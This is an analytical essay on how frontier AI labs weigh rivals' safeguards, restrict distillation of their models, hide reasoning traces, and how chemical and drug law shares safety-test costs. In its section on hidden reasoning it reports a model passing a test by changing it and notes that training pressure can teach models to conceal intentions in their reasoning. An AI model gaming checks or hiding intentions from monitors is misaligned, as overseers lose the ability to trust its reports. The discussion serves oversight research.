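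OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to give public notice when the group does this.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes rivals' conduct an ordinary part of risk assessment. Under the framework, releasing Google's model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. Google DeepMind weighs this alongside other factors, such as how well its own safeguards work and how often people have misused similar models. It does not have to stay stricter than the rival or announce that the comparison affected its decision. The framework excludes rivals' models from the equivalent assessment for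 models that might act against their developers' wishes, which fits the distinction between misuse and accidents. However, Google DeepMind may lower its recommended protection against theft of a model's weights if comparable public models have weaker security.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this approach with two lists, one of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do, and one of more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set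 the pace".

If Anthropic believes that the risk from the whole industry is high and wants to proceed partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must explain this in a published risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

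| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Effect of a rival's weak safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements in that subject | The added risk of a release may count as low | Anthropic may cite them as a reason to proceed despite high overall risk |
| Public notice | Required | Not required by the clause | Required in a risk report, which may have redactions |
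| Duty to stay stricter than the rival | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic's policy also commits it to stronger safeguards in some competitive situations. If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Stronger commitments apply to models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If even one of those competitors cannot, neither delay commitment applies, though Anthropic says it might still pause.

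### Have the labs used these clauses?

None of the three labs seems to have announced that it weakened a safeguard because of a rival. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not done so, since it would have to acknowledge such a change publicly, but it is poor evidence about Google DeepMind, where a comparison with rivals could influence a release decision without outsiders knowing.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026, when Z.ai gave it an obvious opportunity to weaken them by announcing GLM-5.3 and then releasing the model's weights. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded monitoring of its models during training and testing, which required roughly 20%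 of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's stated reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Those measures mostly guard against accidents, where a rival's conduct is irrelevant. But on 1 September, four days after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and promised stronger safeguards for Astra's release, including against misuse for cyberattacks. Since Astra was more capable than GLM-5.3, OpenAI could not easily have argued that attackers already had an equivalent.

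The clause may not last. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but does not seem to have published a replacement.

Anthropic feared a situation in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones pull ahead. Its policy still said in July 2026 that this "has not yet arisen", but Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. Rivals' expected conduct therefore weakened Anthropic's written commitment, though it did not obviously weaken the safeguards on the company's products. Anthropic plans to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones, whatever its rivals do.

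### Is the follower's model really a substitute?

A leader's newest model usually has the most dangerous abilities, and when it comes out, there is normally no equally capable model without safeguards. UK AISI measured a lag of several months on cyber tests, so a lab could use the added-risk argument to relax safeguards on a model that has been out for several months, but not on the one it is about to release. The lab would also have to compare models separately in each subject, since GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits is little evidence of whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

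Attackers may also stay with the service they know. Running GLM-5.3 privately takes expensive hardware and some expertise, while anyone with a payment card can open an account with a leading lab. The least skilled attackers, whom AI helps most, are probably the least likely to switch.

Other attackers will find a private model more useful than a better one that someone else controls. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most cybercriminals are not held back by any single difficult task and would gain more from agents that help at every stage of a break-in. A privately run model can provide that help without a developer watching. For these attackers, $r$ could be close to or above 1, even though GLM-5.2 is much weaker than Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws.

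There is little public evidence of how many attackers have switched. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports Nathan Lambert's view that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Victims often discover attacks late and may never learn which model the attacker used. But if attackers have been slow to adopt GLM-5.3, a leader that removed its own safeguards would give them something easier to use than what they have now.

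Several unprotected models can also do more harm than one. Suppose one model can exploit 50 flaws and another 56, with 30 in common. An attacker with both can exploit 76. A second model also brings in people who would never have used the first. Suppose 60 of 100 attackers will use any unprotected model they can find, while 20 will use only lab B's service and 20 only lab C's. Once lab A releases an unprotected model, there are 60 attacks. If B and C then drop their safeguards, each adds 20 more. Each can say that it added much less than A did, but together they have raised the number of attacks by two-thirds.

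Reasoning about added risk is therefore dangerous when every lab does it. Each lab that relaxes its safeguards becomes part of the baseline from which the next lab measures its own added risk. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would stop this only if OpenAI counted its decision's effect on other labs as well as the attacks its own model made possible.

### How rivals might respond

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how labs' safety choices affect one another. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across most intellectual work. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe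 rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them even if they stopped.

The economists told UChicago News that, in the model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too. A leader that weighs only the harm its own safeguards prevent would overlook this benefit. A clause that lets a lab relax its safeguards when a rival misbehaves makes its commitment less credible.

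In the model, extra resources for each firm always speed up the race, but they reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and increase it when there are many. Followers that take revenue from the leaders could therefore make safety better or worse, depending on the number of firms.

These results are theoretical, and the race they describe differs from the present dispute, in which a fast follower may be content to arrive second with a cheaper product. Such a follower has less reason to slow down when a leader does, and may use the time to catch up.

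### What a temporary lead can buy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It instead gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similar models.

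Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The two models wrote exploits about equally well in Anthropic's tests, so defenders had a lead of nearly five months, in which they found about 70 flaws a day. Anthropic relied on limited release for only the first 63 days of that lead. It then sold Fable 5 to the public and relied on filters to keep the same abilities from attackers. By comparison, Z.ai's own delay gave its security partners two weeks.

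The figure of 10,000 comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution worked, and it counts flaws found rather than flaws fixed. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who may study it to work out what was wrong and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Chmura expected more attacks on known but unpatched flaws in the months after the announcement. Defenders might also have found many of the flaws anyway. Axios pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that Aisle, a security company, claimed to outperform it in several tests. So the lead did give defenders some protection, but probably less than the figure of 10,000 implies.

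An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to worry less about guardrails and more about securing their networks. But securing networks takes time, and a leader's restrictions can provide some of it. The two policies conflict only if restrictions use up money or political attention that would otherwise go to defence, or if they keep the best tools from defenders.

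The time gained from a lead is more useful in some fields than in others. An installed software fix keeps working after the lead ends. Google DeepMind's framework notes that defence against cyberattacks could be automated, while defences against some chemical and biological threats are difficult to build. In biology, five months might not be enough to develop a vaccine, let alone distribute it. Restrictions would still prevent attacks during those months, but they would provide less lasting protection once the lead ended.

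Buying time is reason enough for a leader to restrict a new model if defenders can use the time and the harm avoided outweighs the benefits lost by waiting. But it doesn't justify keeping the same restrictions forever. Once followers have caught up, each safeguard has to be justified by the attacks it still prevents. A filter that adds 1% to running costs is easy to justify even if most attackers have switched to other models. Holding a model back from the public for two months is a much greater sacrifice, and makes little sense once anyone can download an equally capable one.

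## Do labs restrict distillation for safety or for commercial reasons?

A lab can also protect its lead by making its models harder to copy. The leading labs say restrictions on distillation keep dangerous abilities out of models with weak safeguards, but the restrictions protect their sales too. The best clues to which motive matters more are whom the restrictions affect and what they cover.

### Contract terms and account checks

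The simplest restriction is a contract. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid training competing models without its approval, and Google has a similar rule for Gemini. Toner told the senators that academics and other outside researchers commonly distil the labs' models, and that people largely accept this if the resulting model won't compete commercially.

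Contracts do little to stop a foreign company that signs up under false names, and American law gives the labs few other claims. Sokhansanj (2026) explains why distillation is hard to treat as theft in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. Copyright does not cover text that a model wrote without enough human authorship. Patent law fits poorly because distillation does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner tries to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers.

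Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Breaking a service's terms generally doesn't violate the act, but using false accounts to get back in after a ban might.

Labs also check who their customers are. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. In February 2026 it announced stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. It also built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts, and began sharing its findings with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities.

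### Hiding the reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, and showed customers only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it had weighed the user experience, its competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the full reasoning for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. It argued that monitoring would work only if the model could reason freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its content policies. It also did not want customers to see reasoning that might break those policies.

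OpenAI gave a commercial reason and a safety reason in the same announcement. The safety reason concerned monitoring o1 itself, whereas the labs now stress the danger of copies without safeguards.

Labs have a commercial reason to protect full traces. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic trained one student model on complete traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and the second scored 71.8%. Hiding the full traces therefore makes a copied model weaker, but a student model can still learn to program well from summaries.

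### Anthropic's October 2026 defences

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic described a new set of defences and their early results. The first is called preserved thinking. Anthropic gives developers Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and they send it back with each new request so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic's service now rejects the request if the developer has changed an earlier part of the conversation.

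The second defence is a filter that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. 许 reports that it has a false-positive rate below 0.1% and is nearly as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic also lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

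Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these methods cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports this as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company can count only the extraction it detects. The amount of text distillers collect from Claude is also only loosely related to how good their models are. Distillers can switch to a less protected model, so Anthropic wants other developers and cloud companies to add similar defences. The reported delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is the main public sign that these defences have slowed a follower.

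The rule also burdens legitimate developers, many of whom edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or changing which tools the model can use. Anthropic warns in *Preserved thinking* that they may have to adjust their software. Until they do, they can have the service discard the old reasoning, but Claude then answers without it and may use many more tokens. Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created since 31 August 2026, then to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

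A large customer can also notice a false-positive rate just under 0.1%. If the rate is per request, a company that sends 100,000 legitimate requests a day could have almost 100 of them wrongly blocked, and would pay for the blocked requests.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, and puts their traffic in the trillions of tokens. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $8 million if all were input and $40 million if all were output. Even several trillion would be a small part of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Giving up this revenue is also weak evidence of a safety motive, because a company that cared only about profit might refuse the same customers to avoid helping competitors train their models.

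### The reasons the labs give

In its October post, Anthropic put missing safeguards first. It said that distillation lets companies approach the frontier and that they have released the resulting models without comparably strong protections. Its example was Z.ai, which it accuses of distilling cyber capabilities from leading American models. The experiments on smaller models partly support this worry, but a follower can add its own safeguards.

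The labs also cite national security. In February Anthropic warned that foreign labs could pass copied capabilities to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies. Adding safeguards to a copied model would not remove this danger, because a government that runs the model itself can leave them out. If this is the main concern, it justifies keeping capabilities from Chinese companies no matter how careful they are about safety.

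The last reason to restrict distillation is money. Anthropic complains that competitors can acquire powerful abilities for a fraction of the time and money it takes to develop them. OpenAI combined this complaint with its warning about lost safeguards in the February 2026 memo. It sent the memo to the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, a committee with good reason to care about both issues.

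*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that protecting the commercial lead also serves safety, because stopping Chinese companies from copying American models would buy the US time to develop its own models safely. This would work only if American labs used the extra time for safety. Because they also compete with one another, OpenAI might not feel free to delay a release even if DeepSeek slowed down.

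### What the US government has done

The US government has largely accepted the labs' account, but by early December 2026 it had taken little binding action on distillation. On 23 April the White House issued a memo, signed by Kratsios, promising to share information with American labs, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

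In September the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies do three things:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use.
- Subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make those answers less useful as training data.
- Share intelligence with cloud companies and with the services that resell access to models.

The advice on altering answers could harm honest customers, because anyone a lab wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic had tried something similar in June, when it launched Fable 5 with a hidden limit on requests about developing frontier language models. It apologised after an outcry and made the limit visible, as Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

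The main bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced, it would require the government to identify and publicly name foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks". Officials would then decide whether to add offenders to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The president could also freeze their American assets.

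The bill's definition of an attack depends on permission, not on the quality of the copy's safeguards. It covers anyone who, to train another model, extracts a closed model's capabilities by using false credentials, getting around access controls or breaking terms that forbid such training. A French developer could face sanctions for training on Claude's answers without permission, even if its own model had strong safeguards. The penalties apply only to foreigners, so an American developer that did the same and added no safeguards would not face them. The bill's opening section mentions national security, intellectual property and economic competitiveness, but not the loss of safeguards.

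A House committee approved the bill on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, all of them about chips and chipmaking equipment.

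Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Lawmakers had instead turned to restricting government purchases. The Senate's version of the defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers, as well as models distilled from them. A separate House bill would extend a similar ban to the whole federal government. Chinese developers would lose some customers under these bans, whether or not they had copied anything.

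David Sacks, a prominent Trump adviser on AI, suggested that the labs' own defences might make immediate government action less necessary. Sanctions could also hurt American companies. Just Security points out that cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and that companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models would face hard legal questions.

### What critics say

China's commerce ministry rejects the accusations. After the September advisory, a spokesperson called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the US of a double standard and trying to suppress competition. The ministry promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports these remarks in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In July, Beijing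 had already warned the US over threatened sanctions, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

The American agencies and Anthropic agree that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to the fake accounts, the breach of contract and the scale. The ministry did not address those objections in its July reply. It said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but a company that trains on an open-weight model may have the developer's permission. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from Moonshot's openly released Kimi K2.5.

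The charge of a double standard is stronger when it concerns American companies that copied closed models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". In February, Anthropic counted far fewer exchanges with Claude from DeepSeek than from Moonshot or MiniMax. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's activity may have been closer to the ordinary distillation Musk described than to the other two companies' campaigns.

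Other critics point out that the labs trained on other people's work. In 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. It has also faced a lawsuit over collecting text from Reddit. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how American labs defend such collection as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, while demanding action against companies that copy from them. The labs can answer that learning from a public web page differs from opening thousands of fake accounts, but this does not address the lawsuit over the books, because the authors also objected to how Anthropic had obtained them.

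This history weakens the labs' claim to special protection, but it does not affect whether a copy without safeguards is dangerous. Sokhansanj similarly argues that because AI developers have themselves benefited from open-source software and published research, the worry that others are free-riding on them does not justify broad new rights over their models' outputs.

The timing of the disclosures has also drawn attention. CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities* notes that Anthropic repeated its call for stronger export controls when it published its first figures in February. In May, while Trump was visiting China, Anthropic released a policy paper on competition with China that had distillation as a central topic.

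Anthropic links distillation to chip controls. It says that if Chinese labs appear to catch up despite the controls, people may conclude that the controls have failed, when the labs relied partly on copied capabilities. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The argument is coherent, but chip controls also restrain Anthropic's competitors, and the company gains politically if officials attribute Chinese progress to copying. Anthropic had supported the controls for years before these disclosures, so it did not invent the distillation problem to justify them, though it may have timed the disclosures to strengthen the case for them.

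### What each motive predicts

Companies rarely reveal their motives, but a lab that cared only about safety would write different rules from one that cared only about sales.

| Question | Safety motive | Commercial motive | What the labs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train on the model's answers? | Rivals with good safeguards | No rivals | Ban competitors whatever their safeguards |
| Which abilities do they protect? | Dangerous ones | Profitable ones, such as coding | Protect reasoning on every subject |
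| How do they treat American rivals? | According to their safeguards | The same as Chinese rivals | Use the same terms, but mostly accuse Chinese companies in public |
| Do safety researchers get access? | Yes, as much as is safe | Only if it costs little | Tolerate research, but hide the reasoning |

The contract terms support the commercial explanation. They bar distillation by customers who would compete with the lab, even those with good safeguards. A lab worried only about unprotected copies could license its answers to any developer that passed an outside safety test, but none of the leading labs seems to offer such a licence. The labs' tolerance of distillation by academics also fits the commercial explanation, since a university that releases a small model with weak refusals creates some risk but takes no customers. In their defence, the labs can argue that a blanket ban is much easier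 to apply than a judgement about each customer's safeguards.

The evidence on capabilities is more mixed. Fable 5 launched with a distillation filter as well as filters for dangerous subjects, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The distillation filter also protects answers on harmless subjects, so Anthropic might not have needed it if it had wanted only to keep dangerous answers from copiers.

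In February Anthropic said that the Chinese labs had targeted Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", which it listed as agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Anthropic's customers pay for these capabilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI also listed legal work, creative writing and coaching among the skills that DeepSeek copied. They listed customer service, which poses no obvious threat to the public, among the skills that Alibaba copied.

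However, the copiers chose those targets, so the list is better evidence of their motives than of the labs'. Coding skill is also useful for hacking, so a lab that feared cyberattacks would have reason to stop others from copying it, even through harmless answers.

The clearest evidence of labs' motives is how they treat American rivals. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using its coding tools in breach of its terms. OpenAI had safeguards broadly comparable to Anthropic's, so fear of a copy without safeguards cannot explain the decision. Anthropic said that OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Enforcing a commercial rule while exempting safety work suggests that Anthropic cared about both.

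The response to xAI is harder to explain by either motive. OpenAI does not seem to have taken public action against xAI for distilling its models, even though xAI was a direct competitor and its safeguards appeared weak. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations in January 2026 after xAI's Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. Labs may focus on Chinese companies partly because Washington is willing to act against them. The campaigns that Anthropic describes were also probably much larger than anything xAI did, although nobody has published a figure for xAI.

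The labs' treatment of researchers gives some support to both the safety and the commercial explanations. The labs mostly leave academic distillation alone, but the limit Anthropic placed on Fable 5 in June could affect people who train models to study their safety. Requests that trigger the limit now go to the older Opus 4.8. The limit handicaps rival developers, but it also fits a safety concern in the labs' own frameworks, which treat AI that speeds up AI research as potentially dangerous. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the limit altogether.

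### Why both motives can hold

Most restrictions on distillation serve both safety and commercial purposes, so labs rarely have to choose between them. When a follower takes longer to match a model, the leading lab sells more of that model and defenders have more time to fix software flaws. The motives conflict when a rival has good safeguards or the copied skill is harmless. Labs have usually kept the restriction in those cases, so commercial interest probably determines how broad the rules are. Safety may still affect how much effort labs put into enforcing them.

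The labs' commercial motive gives governments a reason to check the safety claim before adding public penalties for breaching a private contract, though the claim may still be true. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether safeguards transfer. In the meantime, he supports helping the labs detect fraudulent accounts and share information about those accounts, but not giving the labs ownership of their models' answers.

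Toner also warns against treating distillation in isolation, because labs have limited staff for monitoring misuse, and staff looking for distillation are not looking for Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks. A lab with a purely commercial motive might accept that tradeoff, but the public would not benefit from it.

### What hidden reasoning costs outsiders

A reasoning trace can reveal problems that don't appear in the final answer. For example, if a model passes a programming test by changing the test instead of fixing the program, the trace may include its plan to do so, while the answer states only that the test now passes. An outside tester who sees only a summary of the trace may miss the plan if the summary omits it.

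Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the traces are still informative. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, concerns incidents in which Anthropic's training put pressure on what Claude wrote in its chain of thought (CoT), another name for the trace. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions, as OpenAI had warned. Redwood argues that mistakes of this kind make a lab's safety assessments less trustworthy and that outsiders struggle to know whether the lab is handling them well. Access to the traces would let outsiders look for signs of the problem, but it would not fully solve it, because a model that had learned to hide its intentions might write innocent-looking traces.

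Researchers who want complete reasoning traces can study open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, but they then learn more about followers' models than about the leaders' newest ones.

Publishing every reasoning trace would give copiers valuable training data. It could also tempt labs to train models to write presentable reasoning, which would make the traces less useful for monitoring. But labs can share traces with outside testers without showing them to every customer. Toner recommends a similar arrangement for other sensitive information, with an independent auditor working inside the company under a confidentiality agreement.

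Most of the other information outsiders need is less useful to copiers than the traces. Toner lists the results of safety tests, the goals a lab trains its models to pursue, why the lab considers its precautions sufficient, and how much it uses AI to automate its research. She notes that this information overlaps very little with the secrets of building a model, so labs cannot use the threat of copying as an excuse to withhold it.

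## Could followers share the cost of safety tests, as drug and chemical makers do?

A leader could charge followers for using its safety tests instead of trying to stop them from copying its models. Makers of pesticides and industrial chemicals already do this under a system called data compensation, in which a company that relies on a rival's safety data to enter a market must by law pay for it. Drug law protects the first company for several years, then lets rivals rely on its trials for free.

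### Pesticides: a head start, then payment

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), nobody may sell an unregistered pesticide in the US, with a few exceptions. To register one, a company must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on its safety or cite data that the EPA already holds. The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Registration of pesticides*, sets two periods of protection for that data:

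- Exclusive use: for 10 years after the EPA first registers a new active ingredient, rivals need the first company's written permission to rely on its data. The company can gain up to three more years by registering minor uses.
- Compensation: for 15 years after a company submits data, rivals can rely on any that is not under exclusive use, provided they offer to pay.

The first period starts at registration and the second at submission, so they overlap. Suppose a company submitted a study in January 2020 and the EPA registered the product in January 2022. Rivals would need the company's permission to use the study until January 2032 and would have to offer payment until January 2035. After that they could use it for free.

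If the companies do not agree on a price, or a way to set one, within 90 days of the offer, either can start binding arbitration. The EPA does not delay the follower's registration while they argue. A follower that refuses to take part or to pay loses its registration, and a first company that refuses to take part loses its right to payment.

Congress settled on these rules in 1978, after an earlier version had failed. The 1972 law had left the EPA to set the price when companies could not agree, but it exempted trade secrets. Companies then claimed that their safety data were trade secrets, and new registrations "ground to a virtual halt", as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985). The EPA also could not find a fair price formula. The head of its pesticide office told Congress in 1977, "We frankly don't know how to do it". In response,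 Congress ended the exemption for safety data, added the exclusive period and sent price disputes to arbitrators.

Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on data for the EPA, challenged the new rules. A trial judge agreed that they gave its competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". The U.S. Supreme Court mostly sided with the government in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). It held that a company submitting data after the 1978 changes knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell. The government might owe Monsanto compensation only for trade secrets submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep them confidential. The Court also accepted Congress's reasons for making companies share data, which were to avoid duplicate research and make it easier for competitors to enter the market. A year later, in the Union Carbide case, it upheld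 binding arbitration.

### Industrial chemicals and drugs

The basic rule of REACH, the EU's chemicals law, is "No data, no market" (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006)). Unlike FIFRA, REACH gives the first company no exclusive period. Under its data-sharing chapter, *Objectives and general rules* (2015), a newcomer must ask the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) whether anyone has already registered the same substance. If someone did so less than 12 years ago, the two companies must try to agree on sharing the studies. The newcomer may repeat most kinds of test, but not tests on vertebrate animals. The first company can ask for a four-month delay to the newcomer's registration, but it cannot refuse to share animal tests. Once a study summary has been on file for 12 years, anyone can use it for free.

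If the talks fail, ECHA can let the newcomer cite the studies if the newcomer proves within two months that it has paid a share of their cost. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) requires companies to itemise the cost of each study and of running the agreement. No company has to pay for data it does not need for its own registration.

In the US, the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets a generic drug maker rely on the original company's clinical trials without paying for them. The generic maker must show that its product contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the body in the same way. A 2010 law created a similar route for biologics, which are medicines made in living cells. Nobody can copy these exactly, so the follower must show that its version is highly similar, with no clinically meaningful differences.

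| System | Period when rivals cannot rely on the data | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US pesticides | 10 to 13 years from registration | Payment until 15 years after submission, then free |
| EU chemicals | None | Payment until 12 years after submission, then free |
| US drugs with a new active ingredient | 5 years, or 4 before a generic maker can apply if it challenges a patent | Free |
| US biologics | 12 years, though rivals can apply after 4 | Free |
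| EU medicines, under rules dating from 2004 | 8 years before rivals can apply, and 10 or 11 before they can sell | Free |

Patents can keep rivals out for longer. EU legislators have been working on a reform that would change some of the European periods for medicines.

### Splitting the bill

Suppose three companies need the same study, which cost €3 million, and together sell €100 million of the chemical a year.

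| Company | Yearly sales | Equal split | Split by market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €60 million | €1 million (1.7% of sales) | €1.8 million (3%) |
| B | €30 million | €1 million (3.3%) | €0.9 million (3%) |
| C | €10 million | €1 million (10%) | €0.3 million (3%) |

If a fourth company joins later and all four split the cost equally, the newcomer pays €750,000 and each of the others gets €250,000 back. The 2016 regulation requires such a refund arrangement, though existing members of older agreements can waive it. The regulation also makes equal shares the default when companies cannot agree on how to divide the cost.

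An equal split is hard on company C, but one argument for it is that the data give each company the same opportunity to compete. Arbitrators reasoned this way in the dispute behind the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002). Griffin had relied on 118 of Cheminova's studies to sell the insecticide malathion, and argued that it should pay less because its market share was smaller. The arbitrators divided the cost almost equally. By contrast, the makers of the weedkiller atrazine divided costs by market share, according to Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*. That is harder under REACH because registrants are not supposed to exchange figures on sales or market shares, so a neutral third party would have to collect them.

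Arbitrators can also charge followers for the time they save. In a dispute that went to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia as *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), arbitrators ordered PPG to pay half of Stauffer's testing costs, or $1,465,000, plus 15 cents for every pound of the weedkiller butylate that PPG sold over ten years. The royalty was partly for letting PPG enter the market sooner. PPG objected that it should owe only a share of the costs, but the judge found that Congress had deliberately left the formula to the arbitrators. Stauffer also objected, claiming that the award was about $50 million too low.

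### Disputes and small companies

Griffin received its registrations in 1998 and began selling malathion, but the arbitrators did not set a price until June 2001, after about 18 months of proceedings with 16 witnesses. They awarded Cheminova $13.3 million plus interest. Griffin contested the award in court and lost in 2002. Letting the follower sell first kept the dispute from delaying competition, but Cheminova waited years for its money and Griffin entered the market without knowing what the data would cost. A large company can absorb a surprise of that size. Taft's *Think Before You Cite* warns applicants that ignoring this liability can be expensive.

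In Europe, ECHA had released 25 decisions on REACH data-sharing disputes by August 2014 (Bergeson & Campbell, *ECHA Releases Data Sharing Dispute Decisions under REACH and BPR*, 2014). Common complaints included unexplained costs, prices that didn't depend on how much of the chemical a company handled, and unjustified yearly price rises (Lexgo, *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions*). Twenty-five is few for a law that covers thousands of substances, but the count may leave out small companies that paid bills they considered unfair because a dispute would have cost more. The European Commission concluded that data sharing had worked less well than expected and that small and medium-sized companies had suffered most, so it introduced the 2016 rules.

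### No data, no sale

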